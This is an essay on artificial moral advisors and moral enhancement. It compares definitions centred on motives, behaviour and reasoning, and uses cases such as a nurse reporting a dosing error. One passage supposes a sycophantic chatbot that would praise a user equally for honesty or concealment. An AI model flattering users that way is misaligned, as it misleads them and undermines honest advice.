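# Artificial moral advisors as a means of moral enhancement

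## What is an artificial moral advisor, and what is moral enhancement?

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that people consult about what they ought to do. Someone might ask it whether to report a colleague's padded expenses, or what a grown child owes a difficult parent. The term originally referred to purpose-built software, but it also covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude when people ask them such questions.

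Moral enhancement is a deliberate intervention that makes someone a morally better agent. Philosophers disagree about what "better" requires. Many accept a motivation requirement, under which an intervention counts as moral enhancement only if it improves the person's moral motives.

Some writers include moral enhancement in the definition of an artificial moral advisor. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, define these advisors as AI systems that people create for moral enhancement. It seems safer to keep the two ideas separate, because it is an open question whether consulting such a system makes anyone morally better.

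### From purpose-built software to the general chatbot

In 2015 the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed "moral artificial intelligence". *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes it as a system that would constantly monitor a user's physiology, mental states and surroundings. It would use these readings to warn the user of likely bias in a decision, or to suggest the best course of action. For instance, it might point out that the user was too tired to reason well about a moral matter.

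*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) gave the idea its present name and illustrated it with everyday examples. A person who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup but throws it in the wrong bin, not knowing what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. A shopper who wants genuinely free-range eggs cannot tell which ones qualify and goes by the picture on the box. The software would take in information from the surroundings, model it according to criteria the user had supplied, carry out a task such as ranking nearby restaurants by how they source their meat, and report the result. Map applications already did this for distance and price, and an American application from the Humane Eating Project did it for vegan, vegetarian and humanely raised food.

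In this design, the user supplies the moral principles. Each piece of advice is implicitly conditional, as in "if these are your principles, then you ought to go to that restaurant". If users could not state their principles, the software would ask them questions and work out a set of rules from the answers. Giubilini and Savulescu based their standard on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, favours nobody, feels no distorting passion and judges like cases alike. They kept most of that description but dropped Firth's assumption that the observer's verdict is the same whoever asks.

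Large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text, were built for general use but turned out to answer moral questions in ordinary prose. Researchers soon began to assess them as moral advisors by comparing their answers with those of humans. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports two such comparisons with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the newspaper's Ethicist column. In one, by a team that included Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School, students, ethics experts and 100 online evaluators saw no significant difference in value between Appiah's advice and that of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the other, by Danica Dillion and colleagues, 900 online evaluators rated the advice of the later GPT-4o as more moral and more trustworthy than Appiah's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a crowd worker's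 quick impression is a poor check on an answer to which Appiah had given long thought. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so the ratings are mainly of historical interest.

Chatbots work differently from the advisor Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, in which the user picks the moral criteria and the software works out what follows from them. People who ask a chatbot about a dilemma usually describe the situation without naming any principles, so the standards in the answer come largely from the way the developer trained the model. The facts come largely from the user. Software that monitored its surroundings could in principle check some facts itself, such as where the rubbish goes, but a chatbot giving advice about a quarrel normally has only one party's account.

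### How many people ask

Chatbot use in general is easy to estimate roughly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. In the summer of 2024, a third had ever used one, though the wording of the question has changed since. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports higher use in a May 2026 survey, in which 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Three months of growth can hardly explain the gap between the two surveys, so any single percentage in this area is best treated as approximate.

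Using chatbots for advice is less common. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 20% of chatbot users, or 10% of all adults, use chatbots "for emotional support or advice". Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a May 2026 survey with the polling firm YouGov, found that 27% of American adults online had used AI in the past six months for some social, emotional or personal purpose, which includes using a chatbot for amusement. Of that group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices, which is also about 10% of adults online.

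The agreement is partly luck, because the questions differ and wording affects the results. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), a fuller report on the same YouGov survey, says that 53% of the same group agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. That would be about 14% of adults online. In the same group, 31% had used AI to deal with major family issues, and 26% to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. Roughly one in ten is a fair estimate of the share of American adults who use AI for personal advice, though it may be a little low.

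None of these figures is a count of moral questions. The closest to one comes from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and ran an automated classifier over them. In about 38,000 (6%), people were asking what they themselves should do. Health, careers, relationships and personal finance made up 76% of these. Ethics was a separate category, smaller than any of those four, the smallest of which held 11%. So the conversations classified under ethics were at most about 0.7% of the 639,000.

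That figure is surely too low as an estimate of how often people seek moral advice. The researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a man who asks whether to tell his wife about an affair would probably be counted under relationships. They also excluded requests for opinions in general terms, which would rule out a question like "is it wrong to eat meat?". Moral questions mostly come up as part of other questions, so a separate category for ethics will miss most of them. Claude's users are also not a representative sample of the public.

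In *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, a Washington Post opinion piece, the psychologist David DeSteno (2026) estimates that millions of people seek specifically moral guidance from chatbots. That is easy to believe, given that a tenth of American adults is over 25 million people. More surprisingly, he reports that studies led by his collaborators Helen Zheng and Liane Young found that the more religious people are, the more often they seek moral guidance from chatbots, even after adjusting for how readily they seek moral advice from any source.

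Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports British polling from October 2026 by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. More than half of the adults who had turned to AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. They may have found it helpful because the advice was good or because it flattered them, and the finding doesn't show what they did afterwards.

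### Drugs, genes and the turn to AI

The first proposals for moral software came out of a debate about using drugs and genetic interventions to improve people morally. In 2008 Thomas Douglas defended biomedical moral enhancement. He understood moral enhancement as any intervention that will foreseeably leave a person with morally better motives than before. Ingmar Persson and Savulescu went further, arguing that humanity needs such interventions. The candidates included genetic selection, genetic engineering and medication. Giubilini and Savulescu mention serotonin as a way to modulate aggression, and propranolol, a heart drug, as a way to reduce racial bias. John Harris instead wanted to improve people's cognitive abilities, so that reasons rather than emotions would guide their actions.

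Biological enhancement met strong opposition. Michael Sandel argued that it would spoil our appreciation of life as something given rather than made to order. Other critics feared for authenticity or human dignity. Giubilini and Savulescu observe that these critics mostly object to the means. People who oppose a morality pill don't object to making people more moral through good schooling.

A separate worry, called the bootstrapping problem, is how anyone could check the result of moral enhancement. Suppose a drug alters a woman's moral dispositions. She has to use those altered dispositions to judge whether the change was good. If the drug has made her too ready to sacrifice one person for the good of several, or so empathetic that she can't refuse anyone, other people may notice before she does.

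An AI advisor seemed to avoid both difficulties. It stays outside the body, and people can consult or ignore it as they please. They can also step back and assess its advice before taking it, which they cannot do with a mood. Advice that seems wrong might even be useful, because it would prompt users to ask whether the advice or the principles behind it were at fault. Giubilini and Savulescu claim only that critics of drugs would need a new objection to software, not that software is preferable to drugs. They also admit that the bootstrapping problem is not fully solved, because users judge the advice by the same principles that went into it.

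A drug that calms an aggressive man changes him, which is why critics object to it and also why it may have made him better. Software that leaves the person alone avoids the objection about tampering, but it is then much less obvious what in the person has improved.

### Four things that advice can change

Giubilini and Savulescu describe several ways in which people fall short of their own moral standards. They lack relevant information or fail to use it. They misjudge, as when racist intuitions distort a convinced egalitarian's view of a case. They also judge correctly but fail to act, through weakness of will or because hunger has made them irritable. Landes and colleagues illustrate the same failings with charity. A donor may give without knowing how the charity spends the money, may favour a cause at home because it is more moving, or may know that she should give but spend the money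 on frivolous things instead.

The last donor's trouble has two parts, her motive and her behaviour. Separating them gives four things that advice might change: a person's information, their moral judgement (their view of what is right or wrong), their motive and their behaviour.

Suppose Daniel is selling an old car that makes a grinding noise when it stops, and he asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot tells him that the brakes may be about to fail, but this changes only his information. He still thinks buyers should look out for themselves, still wants the full price, and says nothing to the buyer. Suppose instead that he already knew about the brakes, and the chatbot's argument convinces him that silence would be wrong. This changes only his judgement. He still says nothing, because he wants the money more than he wants to do right.

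In another version, Daniel already thought he ought to disclose the fault and intended to, but only because he feared a lawsuit. The chatbot suggests that he picture the buyer driving her children to school. He discloses the fault as planned, but now he does it for their sake. The facts, his verdict and his action are the same as before, and only his motive has changed. In a final version, Daniel wants no advice. He asks the chatbot to write the advertisement, the draft mentions the brakes because he mentioned them, and he posts it without reading it. The buyer gets an honest advertisement, but what Daniel knows, thinks and wants has not changed.

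Real conversations will often change several of these at once, and some philosophers doubt that a sincere moral judgement could leave a person's motives unchanged. The distinctions still matter for what an experiment can establish. Researchers can measure judgement by finding that people answer a dilemma differently after reading AI advice, or measure behaviour by counting donations, but neither result shows what motivated people.

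The person deciding which bin to put a cup in already cares about the environment, so the advice supplies a missing fact rather than a better motive. Giubilini and Savulescu regard this as helping someone be a better moral agent by their own standards, and in one sense it does, since more cups end up in the right bin. But Erler and Müller's distinction between tools and enhancements complicates this description. A calculator does arithmetic for people without making them better at it. On the usual view, that makes it a useful tool and not an enhancement, which would have to alter the person's own functioning. Erler and Müller use the broader term "intellectual augmentation" to cover both. They note that the contrast can be resisted by appealing to the extended mind thesis, on which a device outside the head can be part of a person's mind. Someone who accepts this thesis could say that the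 person and the calculator together have become better at arithmetic.

The contrast is harder to dismiss when it concerns morality. Few people mind whether an accountant can do long division unaided, so long as the accounts are right, but it seems to matter whether Daniel can make moral decisions unaided. If he consults a chatbot about every car he sells from now on, and every advertisement is honest, his buyers are certainly better off. Landes and colleagues insist that this is not the point at issue, since a person can do the right thing without becoming a better person. The question is whether someone who acts better after consulting an AI has improved.

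## What does it take to change someone's motives rather than only their behaviour?

Many philosophers think that whether a person has improved depends on why she now acts as she does. Suppose a nurse gives a patient twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller. The patient comes to no harm, and nobody else notices. The nurse asks a chatbot whether she should report the mistake. It advises her to, and she does.

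She might have done it because she feared that the next audit of the drug cupboard would expose her, or because she wanted the chatbot to tell her how brave she was. Perhaps her colleagues all report their errors and she didn't want to be the exception. She might have done what the AI told her without further thought, or she might have thought that she owed the patient the truth.

The hospital receives the same form in all five cases. Under the motivation requirement, only the nurse who thinks she owes the patient the truth is clearly a candidate for moral enhancement, and even she qualifies only if the conversation helped give her that motive. If she already felt that way and only wanted to check the procedure, the advice was useful but did not change her motives.

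### Three definitions

*Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008) gives the oldest of three influential definitions of the term. On this definition, a change that someone makes to herself is a moral enhancement if one could reasonably expect it to give her "morally better future motives, taken in sum" than she would have had without it. Douglas defines a motive as a mental or neural state or process that will cause a person to act unless other motives oppose it.

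Douglas judges motives "taken in sum", so if the conversation leaves the nurse more honest with patients but contemptuous of colleagues who make mistakes, he would weigh all her motives together. Weakening emotions that interfere with good motives, such as racial aversion or a violent temper, also counts as enhancement for him. Advice might therefore satisfy his definition without adding any new concern for others, if it calmed a resentment that had stopped the nurse from caring about a difficult patient. His definition allows any means of changing motives, including a pill, self-examination or a chatbot.

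Douglas says that people morally enhance themselves *if* they improve their motives, not *only if*, so he gives a sufficient condition rather than a requirement. He mentions other things "moral enhancement" could mean, such as becoming more virtuous or behaving more morally, but sets them aside. He also does not claim that the enhanced person will necessarily act better.

Persson and Savulescu (2017) argue in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* that a moral enhancement must strengthen a person's disposition to try to do what she thinks she morally ought to do, and to try "for its own sake" rather than for a reward or to avoid punishment. Making her more likely to succeed is not enough. Learning to swim, or buying spectacles to read the instructions on rescue equipment, makes it easier to save drowning people, but they deny that this is moral enhancement in any useful sense. Their requirement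 poses a problem for the moral software that Savulescu proposed with Giubilini in the same year. A program that tells a willing recycler which bin to use seems, like the spectacles, to help her do what she is already trying to do rather than strengthen her disposition to try.

Making people more motivated to do "what you think you ought" can make them act worse if their moral beliefs are mistaken. A nurse who sincerely believes that loyalty to colleagues comes before honesty with patients will cover up more errors if she becomes more determined to do what she thinks is right. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, observes that Persson and Savulescu came to distinguish an enhancement that ensures an improvement in morality from one that only makes people more motivated to be moral, a distinction they had not stressed in 2008. Persson and Savulescu argue that motivation needs to be combined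 with moral reasoning, so that people get better at trying to do what they really ought to do. The motives they want to strengthen are altruism and a sense of justice.

Landes and colleagues adopt the requirement. They hold that rewards, punishments and "mere conformity to moral norms or advice" do not "by themselves" improve anyone as a moral agent, though they allow that rewards and punishments sometimes change motives. On this view, a nurse who does exactly what a wise chatbot recommends does not become a better moral agent just by following its advice.

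Landes and colleagues call their conception minimal because they think most ethical theories require some sacrifice of self-interest. They quote Persson and Savulescu's claim that greater willingness to sacrifice one's interests for others is a moral enhancement "on any account of morality". Douglas, more carefully, points out that more sympathy would probably not improve someone already overwhelmed by it. A nurse who takes every colleague's Christmas shift and cannot refuse a patient anything may need to be less willing to sacrifice herself, so the minimal conception is not quite as neutral as it sounds.

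### Why the motive should matter

Immanuel Kant's example of a shopkeeper explains much of the requirement's appeal. The shopkeeper charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing, but few people would admire him for it. Velleman contrasts him with a man who would rather shortchange his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. Kant held that only the second man's honesty has moral worth. The nurse who reports for fear of an audit is like the first man.

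In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly defines the moral worth of an action as the extent to which it reflects well on the person who does it, which she distinguishes from how desirable the action is. Suppose two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to. The compassionate donor deserves more praise, although both gifts do equal good. The other donor is similar to the nurse who reports because the AI advised it.

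Kant thought the shopkeeper's honesty was worth little because a motive unconnected with morality will sometimes produce right actions but often produce wrong ones. The shopkeeper will cheat when cheating is profitable. Arpaly thinks this explanation is incomplete. If the pursuit of profit always led to right actions, the shopkeeper would be perfectly reliable, but his honesty would still seem accidental. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel.

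The difference between these explanations matters for AI advice. A developer might one day build a chatbot that praises its users only when they have acted well, and a nurse might be honest with a patient because she craves that praise. If the only problem with the shopkeeper's motive is that it is unreliable, there would be little wrong with the nurse's motive. On Arpaly's account, her honesty would still be an accident, because her reason for being honest has nothing to do with the patient.

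Philosophers also disagree about what the right motive is. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe two views. On the first, an action has moral worth if and only if the person does it because it is right. On the second, she must do it because of the features that make it right, such as relieving suffering or respecting a person. Arpaly defends the second view with two cases. Ron, an extremist, wants to kill a woman but refrains because he wants to do right and believes that it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew, though not wrong to kill people in general. His wish to do right leads him to the right action only by luck. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huck deserves praise because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself and is responding to that.

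A nurse who reports because she owes the patient the truth is motivated by something that makes reporting right. A nurse who reports because the AI said so may simply be obedient, or she may want very much to do right and trust the AI to know what that is. In the second case, she has a moral motive of the kind the first camp values and has taken only the verdict from the AI. Whether that is good enough depends on the arguments about deference.

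Moral worth belongs to actions, while moral enhancement happens to people, so moving from one to the other takes a further step. If the nurse deserves no credit for reporting an error out of fear, she deserves none for doing so a hundred times, and an intervention that produced only more fearful reports would give nobody a reason to think better of her. This seems right, but it assumes that becoming morally better means deserving more credit, which someone who cares mainly about the patients may not accept.

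### When the advice is itself the reward or the threat

An advisor's advice can contain incentives as well as reasons, so incentives don't come only from hospitals and colleagues. The chatbot might warn the nurse that the pharmacy checks its stock every Friday, mention that most nurses in her position report such errors, or tell her that owning up takes real courage. It might also point out that a patient who doesn't know about the overdose can't tell the next doctor about it. One short reply could include all four remarks, but only the last directs her attention to the patient.

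A close reading of the reply won't show which part moved her. The remark about other nurses might pressure her to conform, or reassure her that the hospital treats honest mistakes fairly. One nurse will hear the factual warning about the stock check as a threat, and another will hear it as a procedural detail. Praise can inform her as well as please her, since "you put the patient first" identifies what was good about the act.

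Praise from a chatbot is an unreliable incentive because a model prone to sycophancy, the tendency to approve of whatever users do, might have congratulated the nurse just as warmly for keeping quiet and sparing the patient needless worry. A nurse who wanted only the model's approval would then have had no reason to choose honesty, so Kant's complaint about unreliable motives applies fully to her.

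The instruction to report can also influence her without praise or warning. If she consults a chatbot every day, following its recommendations can become a custom of the ward, like wearing the uniform, and she may report for that reason.

### Testing for the motive

Nobody can see a motive directly, but people with different motives would act differently if their circumstances changed. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, uses this idea to assess actions with more than one motive. For example, a politician might volunteer at a food bank both to relieve suffering and to help her career, when either motive alone would have been enough. To judge whether her concern for the poor deserves any credit, Benjamin Ferguson suggests imagining that volunteering does nothing for her career, while Barbara Herman suggests imagining that it would damage her career.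 Fearnley prefers Herman's more demanding test. If the politician would stay at home on learning that the press planned to call her a hypocrite, then her good deed depended on her motives happening to align.

Several philosophers have objected that such tests measure a person's character rather than the worth of what she did. Fearnley replies that the tests measure the strength of one motive. The objection matters much less for moral enhancement, since the aim there is to find out whether the person's dispositions have changed.

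Four changes of circumstance are useful for telling the nurse's possible motives apart. The first is to take away the chatbot (the removal test). The second is to take away the audience, so that no record would reveal the error and she can report it anonymously, with neither blame to fear nor credit to gain. In the third, her manager and colleagues would rather she kept quiet. The fourth is to present her with a different kind of mistake: she told an anxious patient his scan was clear before the result had arrived. Nobody audits this kind of slip, and the ward has no custom about it. The table gives the likely results if each nurse has only one motive.

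| Why she reported | No chatbot | No audience | Reporting is costly | A different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of an audit | Reports | Keeps quiet | Reports if the audit frightens her more | Keeps quiet |
| The chatbot's praise | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Reports if she wants the praise enough | Owns up if she expects praise for it |
| Colleagues do it | Reports | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |
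| The AI said so | Keeps quiet, or repeats a remembered rule | Reports | Depends on the AI's hold over her | Asks the AI again |
| She owes the patient the truth | Reports | Reports | Reports, up to a point | Owns up |

Landes and colleagues rely on the removal test, which they call "decoupling". They argue that people who merely follow an advisor's recommendations will return to their previous moral state when they can no longer consult it. If the nurse stops reporting, her good conduct depended on the chatbot. But this doesn't show that she lacks a good motive, because she may want to do right as much as ever and be unsure what that requires. Landes and colleagues themselves blame the relapse on a lack of moral understanding (a grasp of why something is right or wrong), which is different from not caring.

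Passing the removal test shows even less about a nurse's motives. The nurse who copies her colleagues passes easily, and so does the one who fears audits, because the audits continue. The obedient nurse may also pass if she remembers that the advisor's last answer was "report it". Although the test is good at detecting dependence on the advisor, it is a poor way to identify what motivates a nurse who no longer depends on it.

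Removing the audience can expose fear, the desire for praise and the wish to fit in, but not a nurse's desire to impress herself. Arpaly discusses Madame Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor after her first affair ends badly and loses interest in orphans when the next lover arrives. She seems to be in love with the romance of being moral. A nurse with a similar motive might secretly report every error for a month. Observing her for a year would tell us more, but she couldn't know about it, because the researchers would then become an audience.

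When asking whether someone would still act well if it were harder, Fearnley counts only circumstances that are fairly normal for the action, meaning that they are common and that things are going as they are supposed to. In Fearnley's example, Aisha runs a marathon for charity but would not have run it had she broken her ankle at the start line, and nobody thinks less of her for that. The same restriction applies to a case from Julia Markovits, in which a man saves a group of strangers at great personal risk but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him at the same moment. Such a coincidence is too strange to count against him. The nurse can fairly be tested by a week of cold treatment in the staff room, but probably not by the loss of her career. Fearnley admits that there is no exact number of situations in which a person must act well.

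A person's willingness to endure hardship also shows how strong their motive is more than what kind of motive it is. A nurse who is terrified of auditors may endure as much as one who cares deeply about patients, unless the hardship is chosen to set her particular motive against honesty. Her inner struggle should not count in her favour either. Fearnley describes two workers who each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF, Kirke after hours of painful deliberation and Lola without hesitation. Kirke does not deserve more credit merely because he was tempted, and an experimenter who took agonising as a sign of moral motivation would wrongly rank him above Lola.

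Changing the case mainly tests understanding. If the nurse understands why the patient is owed the truth about his medicine, she should see that he is also owed it about his scan, and that the same reason doesn't apply when she gives the wrong dose to a training dummy. But someone can understand why honesty matters and still not care, as a skilled con artist must. What she does about the scan is therefore better evidence of her motive than what she writes about it in an exam. Her own explanation is weak evidence either way, because people can act from good motives they don't recognise, as Huckleberry Finn does when he helps Jim escape while believing it is wrong.

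In the table, only the nurse who acts because she owes the patient the truth acts well throughout, so the tests are much more informative together than separately. Real people will have several motives at once, so their results will be messier. Even if a nurse passed every test, that would show only that she has a good motive now. To attribute that motive to the chatbot's advice, researchers would need to know how she behaved before, or to compare her with similar nurses who never consulted a chatbot, because Douglas's definition depends on the motives she would otherwise have had.

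### Can reward and conformity produce better motives?

Excluding reward and punishment may be too quick. Parents praise children for telling the truth long before the children understand why it matters, and many of them grow up honest. Aristotle held more generally that people become just by doing just things. *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* (Schaefer, 2015) lists education, incentives and social pressure as the traditional methods of inculcating values. If those methods cannot make anyone morally better, it is hard to explain how most good people became good.

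The same could happen to the nurse who fears audits. She reports her first few errors because she is worried about the auditors. Reporting leads her to talk with patients, some of whom are grateful and some of whom are angry that she nearly said nothing. After two years she would feel ashamed to hide a mistake from them, and she has stopped thinking about the drug cupboard. Her motive is now concern for the patients, even though she began reporting out of fear.

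Conformity can develop in a similar way, because people can endorse a norm as well as obey it. A nurse may start reporting errors because everyone on the ward does, and later come to think they are right to. She then has two motives, like Fearnley's politician, and her wish to fit in need not count against her. If she moved to a hospital where nurses covered up one another's errors, she would be uncomfortable and might object, whereas a nurse who had only conformed would adopt the new custom.

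People's motives can also improve when they had bad reasons for what they did. Douglas considers the objection that when people deliberately change their own motives, the new motives are only as good as the reasons for making the change. He answers with the example of a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally to protest against Jews moving to his city. He is sickened by his fellow protesters' behaviour and impressed by the conduct of the horrified Jewish onlookers, and he leaves with much less aversion to Jews. His motives have improved, although he went for racist reasons. By the same reasoning, a nurse who at first craved a chatbot's praise could come to really care about patients.

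Defenders of the motivation requirement can accept all this and reply that reward, punishment and conformity count as moral enhancement when, and only when, they change the motive. Landes and colleagues leave room for this reply with the words "by themselves", which can be read in two ways. The phrase could mean that behaving well for a reward is not the same as having a better motive. That is true, and habituation is not a counterexample to it. The phrase could also mean that rewards can never be enough to produce a better motive. That is a psychological claim, and Landes and colleagues' own concession that rewards sometimes change motives counts against it. Persson and Savulescu's remark that acts performed under sanctions "do not make people morally better" is ambiguous in the same way. The requirement is defensible if it concerns the outcome of an intervention and leaves the choice of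 method open.

On this reading, the exclusion mostly affects what counts as evidence. If a hospital thanked nurses for every report and the number of reports doubled, that would show that thanking them increases reporting. To show that its nurses had become better people, the hospital would have to stop thanking them and see who kept reporting. Even then, some might continue out of routine, filling in the form as automatically as they wash their hands. Arpaly denies moral worth to behaviour that comes from a mechanism rather than a reason, so a habit has to grow into a concern before it counts. The mistake about the scan would help to distinguish habit from concern, because routine does not cover it.

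Habituation also depends on the reward becoming unnecessary. Parents praise a child's honesty less often as the child grows up, and eventually the child has to be honest without praise. A chatbot can keep praising the nurse for every report throughout her career. She may come to care about her patients long before she retires, but while the praise continues, she and others have little chance to find out whether she does.

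## Is better motivation the right standard for moral enhancement?

The nurse's manager might not care much why she reports her mistakes. He needs nurses who can recognise their errors and who report them. Several philosophers think that moral enhancement is at least partly about improving such judgement and behaviour, so better motivation is not the only proposed standard.

The philosopher David DeGrazia names motivation, insight and behaviour as three things that an intervention might improve. He takes motivation to include character traits as well as the general will to do right. Insight is an understanding of what is right that a person can use when deciding. Behaviour improves when it conforms more closely to appropriate moral norms. Better motivation and better insight both tend to improve behaviour. Someone who already wants to do right, for example, will do so more often once she is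 better at recognising what is right. DeGrazia thinks better motivation is more clearly a moral improvement than better insight is, but he doesn't require better motivation for moral enhancement.

Raus and colleagues (2014), in *On defining moral enhancement*, sort definitions by whether they require better behaviour or better reflection. A definition could also accept either change or require both. Their test case is Jack, who is in prison for molesting a child and, despite much therapy, cannot see why it was wrong. Surgeons sedate him against his will and implant a chip that stops him from doing it again. His thinking does not change, so this is moral enhancement if the standard is behaviour, but only behaviour control if the standard is reflection.

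Neither question is about motives. Daniel would have told the buyer about his car's brakes for fear of a lawsuit, but now he tells her for her children's sake. He acts as he would have acted anyway and may reason as he did before. He belongs in the one category where nobody looks for moral enhancement, although he is the purest example of meeting the motivation requirement. Counting sympathy as a moral capacity, as DeGrazia does, would move him to another category, but "reflecting differently" would then describe his change poorly. It seems better to ask about motives separately.

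Even Douglas, who gave the best-known definition in terms of motives, later broadened it. Raus and colleagues quote a later version that requires better "motives or behaviour", which Jack's chip would satisfy. An encyclopedia entry by Lisa Forsberg and Douglas also gives doing the right thing more often and acting from the right motives as alternative examples of moral improvement.

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler division for AI advice. Narrow enhancement helps people choose or act more morally than they otherwise would, and broad enhancement improves their moral motives or character. Under the motivation requirement, roughly, only broad enhancement counts. Insight is harder to classify. Helping someone make a single better choice is narrow enhancement, but Aristotelians consider a lasting ability to judge well part of good character, so improving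 that ability would be broad.

### Harris on reasoning and the freedom to do wrong

Harris would judge moral enhancement by whether people have become better at thinking about ethics. Raus and colleagues quote his view that it means "enhancing our ability to think ethically", which he contrasts with making people more likely to react in ways that others approve of. In *Moral enhancement and freedom* (2011), he argues that attempts to enhance particular moral emotions are unlikely to succeed. He puts more trust in upbringing, education and technologies that improve thinking in general. One reason to doubt the emotional approach is that a drug against aggression might also remove the anger that a grave injustice deserves, a point Lara (2021) repeats in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*.

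Harris also worries about freedom. He borrows Milton's phrase about humans being "free to fall", and argues that doing right is neither a choice nor a virtue unless people can also choose to do wrong. The usual illustration is Savulescu and Persson's thought experiment of the God Machine, which monitors everyone's intentions and changes the mind of anyone who decides to commit a murder or a rape. On Harris's view, the machine prevents these crimes without morally improving anyone. Savulescu and Persson agree that it does not morally enhance the people it controls, but they defend it because of the suffering it would prevent. The two sides therefore disagree less about what moral enhancement is than about how much freedom is worth.

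DeGrazia answers Harris by pointing out that he himself is psychologically incapable of stabbing someone he believes to be innocent and harmless, because of the values he holds. He argues that his restraint is free because he prefers it, endorses that preference, and would not feel alienated from the influences that gave it to him. This seems right. If a conversation with a chatbot made a nurse care so much about her patients that she could no longer bring herself to deceive one, her inability to lie would be no objection to the chatbot's influence.

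Ordinary advice hardly threatens the freedom to do wrong, because the user can ignore it. According to *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, interventions that work directly on emotions and motives are more controversial than those that help people understand morally relevant information. Lara is concerned with self-determination rather than the freedom to do wrong. Self-determination requires people to act on values they have examined and accepted as their own, and to have enough resolve to do so. By this standard, an AI system could undermine autonomy while leaving every option open. For example, Lara objects to a companion robot that exploits users' mental shortcuts to steer them towards a particular theory of justice, but not to one that encourages them to stop and think.

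### Better ways of forming moral views

Improving people's moral judgement seems to require knowing the right answers in advance, and people disagree about those. Schaefer therefore distinguishes direct moral enhancement, which aims at particular ideas, motives or behaviour, from indirect moral enhancement, which makes people more reliable without specifying what they should conclude. He prefers the indirect kind because, like John Stuart Mill, he thinks disagreement is valuable.

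Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, work out what the indirect approach would involve. They start from an early paper by John Rawls, which described "competent judges" by their abilities rather than their opinions. They identify six capacities: logical competence, a clear grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, willingness to change one's mind, an ability to imagine what other people experience, and avoidance of bias. Logical competence, for example, helps people notice that they cannot consistently believe that all corrupt politicians deserve punishment, that their favourite politician is slightly corrupt, and that she should go unpunished. Schaefer and Savulescu say only that these capacities generally make people more likely to reach correct moral judgements, so someone with all six could still be unreliable.

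Schaefer and Savulescu's six-item list requires very little motivation. They include empathy but deliberately leave out sympathy, because wanting to relieve suffering already involves a moral position. They also include willingness to change one's mind, but that is a motive to revise beliefs rather than to help anyone. They leave out overcoming weakness of will, which they regard as a possible supplement. A selfish man could therefore improve in all six respects, have a clearer idea of what he should do with his money, and still spend it all on himself.

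### If results are what matter

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their effects, could find the emphasis on the agent's motivation misplaced. Utilitarians care less about how a person came to act well than about the good she does. Raus and colleagues suggest that controlling behaviour may be enough for some utilitarians, and Liu and colleagues think that an artificial moral advisor is least controversial from a utilitarian point of view.

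DeGrazia is not committed to consequentialism, but he gives it considerable weight. He imagines that moral enhancement reduced everyone's freedom by a quarter and, as a result, ended war and starvation and gave everyone the basic necessities of life. He would accept this trade-off. Most people probably would too, but that shows only that the intervention would be worthwhile, not that it would make anyone a better person. Similarly, a bank that redesigns its cheques to prevent forgery gets better results without making forgers more honest.

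A consequentialist could reply that being a good person just means having dispositions that tend to do good. Motives still matter on this view, because kind people usually do more good than people who need constant supervision. But a motive's value depends on its effects, so vanity would be as good as kindness wherever it produced as many donations. Arpaly's account of moral worth was meant to resist this conclusion, but consequentialists will accept it.

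Good behaviour can also have bad results. *When bad people do good things* (2014), a commentary on DeGrazia, discusses his assumption that more frequent right action would help to make the world better. Daniel's honest advertisement might send the buyer to a dishonest seller whose car is even more dangerous, so the outcome would be worse even though Daniel had behaved better. A study that counts good deeds therefore doesn't measure whether their results are good.

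### A fanatic finds his resolve

Viktor belongs to a strict church that tells families to shun anyone who leaves, and his daughter has left. He sincerely believes he ought to cut her off, but he misses her, so he calls her every Sunday and feels ashamed afterwards. He consults an advisor of the kind Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, which accepts the user's principles. Liu and colleagues note that the design includes some fixed limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal, but these would not rule out shunning. The advisor helps Viktor keep to his principles, and he stops calling her.

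Viktor now tries harder to do what he thinks he ought to do, as Persson and Savulescu want. He has also given up something he loved and gained nothing from it. If shunning his daughter is wrong, as most people outside his church would think, it is hard to see him as a better man than he was when he gave in and phoned her.

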